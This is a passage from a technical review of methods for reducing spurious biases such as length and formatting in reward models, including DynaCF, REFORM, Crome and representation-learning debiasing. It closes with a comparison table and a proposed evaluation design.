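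The weights have to be updated as the reward model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor predictor of which pairs will teach them.

DynaCF still depends on a list of attributes. Its rules cover length, formatting, verbosity and tone, with further rules for mathematics and code, such as removing unsupported claims about a program's efficiency. If a preference pair leads the model to reward some other attribute, the pair keeps its full weight unless one of the rules also changes that attribute. RM-Bench varies length and markdown, which are both on the list, so these results don't show that DynaCF protects against unlisted attributes.

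A longer list also seems to help. Adding the mathematics and code rules raised overall RM-Bench accuracy from 71.5% to 73.1%. But the largest gain was in safety, where the new rules don't apply, so some of the improvement may be variation between runs.

In the same study, the researchers also trained on the altered pairs while reweighting. Overall accuracy fell from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, depending on how much weight those pairs had, but stayed above the 69.0% from ordinary training. This doesn't show that reweighting is better than augmentation, because the researchers never tested the extra pairs without reweighting. In addition, a plainer chosen response wins in these pairs, whereas named augmentation usually makes a styled rejected response lose.

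### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) comes closest to training without a list of attributes. Its method, REFORM, uses the reward model to guide a language model towards answers that the reward model will score incorrectly.

To find good answers with low rewards, they start with a policy that follows the human preferences. At each step, they choose among the policy's most probable next tokens, mainly favoring the one that lowers the reward most. A second term in the selection rule keeps the text fluent. To find bad answers with high rewards, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and favor the tokens that raise the reward most.

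They run this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence. A supposedly good new answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original rejected response, as does a supposedly bad one that scores above the original chosen response. They add these failures to the data with the correct labels and retrain the reward model.

The search found failures among preferred responses more effectively than the attribute-based prompting of Jiang and colleagues, and about as effectively among rejected ones. The comparison did not include reward models trained on the failures each method found.

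REFORM also made Mistral-7B reward models more robust on average across four changes to the text: added verbosity, and harmful words that were capitalized, repeated or misspelled, although robustness to capitalization got slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one safety dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both drops could be due to chance.

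REFORM labels each answer according to the policy that wrote it. If the policy meant to write good answers produces a bad one, and the reward model rightly scores it low, REFORM treats the low score as a mistake and trains the reward model to raise it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human judgements on the new answers, which would reduce this risk but add cost.

They also point out that the search finds failures without explaining them. To use the search to help choose attributes, a developer could read the failures, or have a language model group them, and add the recurring features to the list of candidates for an audit.

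### Guarantees and what they assume

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors, some of them spurious, generate every prompt and response. They try to recover the non-spurious factors and train the reward model on those alone. They prove that these factors can be recovered in two situations.

In the first, the developer can measure a proxy for the unwanted attribute, such as response length. The proof that the method removes the bias requires that the text determine the hidden factors and that changes in length sufficiently affect the spurious ones. The method may also discard useful signals, because it keeps only factors that are statistically independent of length. If complete answers tend to be longer, for example, it would discard completeness.

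In the second situation, nobody measures the attribute, and the developer has ratings from several people. The method assumes that each person's reward is a linear combination of some of the factors, and it keeps only the factors that all the raters share. This works only if every rater uses every quality factor and no spurious factor influences all of them.

Suppose one rater values accuracy, completeness and lists, while another values accuracy, completeness and length. The reward keeps the factors they share, accuracy and completeness, as intended. But it would also keep lists if both raters liked them, and it would lose accuracy if one rater never checked facts. Both problems are plausible, because one audit found a shared taste for lists and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors.

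Ng and colleagues test only the first situation, so the version they have tried still needs a named attribute.

### Comparing named and unnamed attributes

The table compares these methods with rewrites that vary named style attributes.

| Method | What someone must specify | Extra work | Can the developer tell what changed? | How it could lose or distort a useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named style rewrites | Style attributes | Often 500 to 1,000 rewrites per attribute, plus an audit | Yes, from the audit before and after | By penalizing style that readers want |
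| Crome | Nothing in advance; a language model lists quality attributes | About 600,000 rewrites, costing roughly $120 | Only with a separate audit | By rewarding a style attribute listed as quality |
| DynaCF | Rules for changing the surface | 12% to 13% more compute | Partly, from which rules move the scores | By giving less weight to pairs where style helped |
| REFORM | No attributes, but policies that reliably write good and bad answers | A guided search on 5% of pairs | No, it gives examples without causes | By training on wrongly labelled answers |
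| Ng and colleagues | A measured attribute, or raters with different biases | A second model to recover hidden factors | Yes, if the attribute is measured | By discarding quality that correlates with the attribute |

Crome's cost per rewrite is low because a fast model writes the rewrites and no people vote on them. That figure covers only the model's output, and naming and checking attributes takes further calls. Rewrites that target named attributes need far fewer generations, and most of their cost is for human votes. A developer who uses a method without named attributes will still need those votes to find out whether length or flattery still gets too much reward.

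The evidence doesn't show which approach works best. Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and an ordinary reward model on the same base models and data, and Crome kept its advantage when they gave RRM up to 50% more data. Liu and colleagues compared DynaCF only with ordinary training on the same models, because the other reward models in their results differ in both base model and training data. The REFORM paper likewise compares its trained reward models with the originals. None of these papers trains the same reward model with Crome, DynaCF and REFORM, or compares any of them with rewrites that target attributes named in an audit. *BIASREDUCER* compares attribute rewrites with RRM, but not with these newer methods.

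A fair test would start from one reward model and give each method the same budget. It would audit the results on attributes from the named list and on others withheld from whoever built the training data. Rewrites that target named attributes should do well on the first group, so the case for methods that don't name attributes depends on how they do on the second. The test should also evaluate policies to check for bias substitution, whereas DynaCF's evaluation covers only the reward model.

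Until someone runs such a test, a developer can combine the approaches, using pairs that vary a named attribute for large biases that an audit has confirmed, and pairs that vary quality for part of the remaining data. The developer should first check the language model's list of quality attributes for entries such as confidence.
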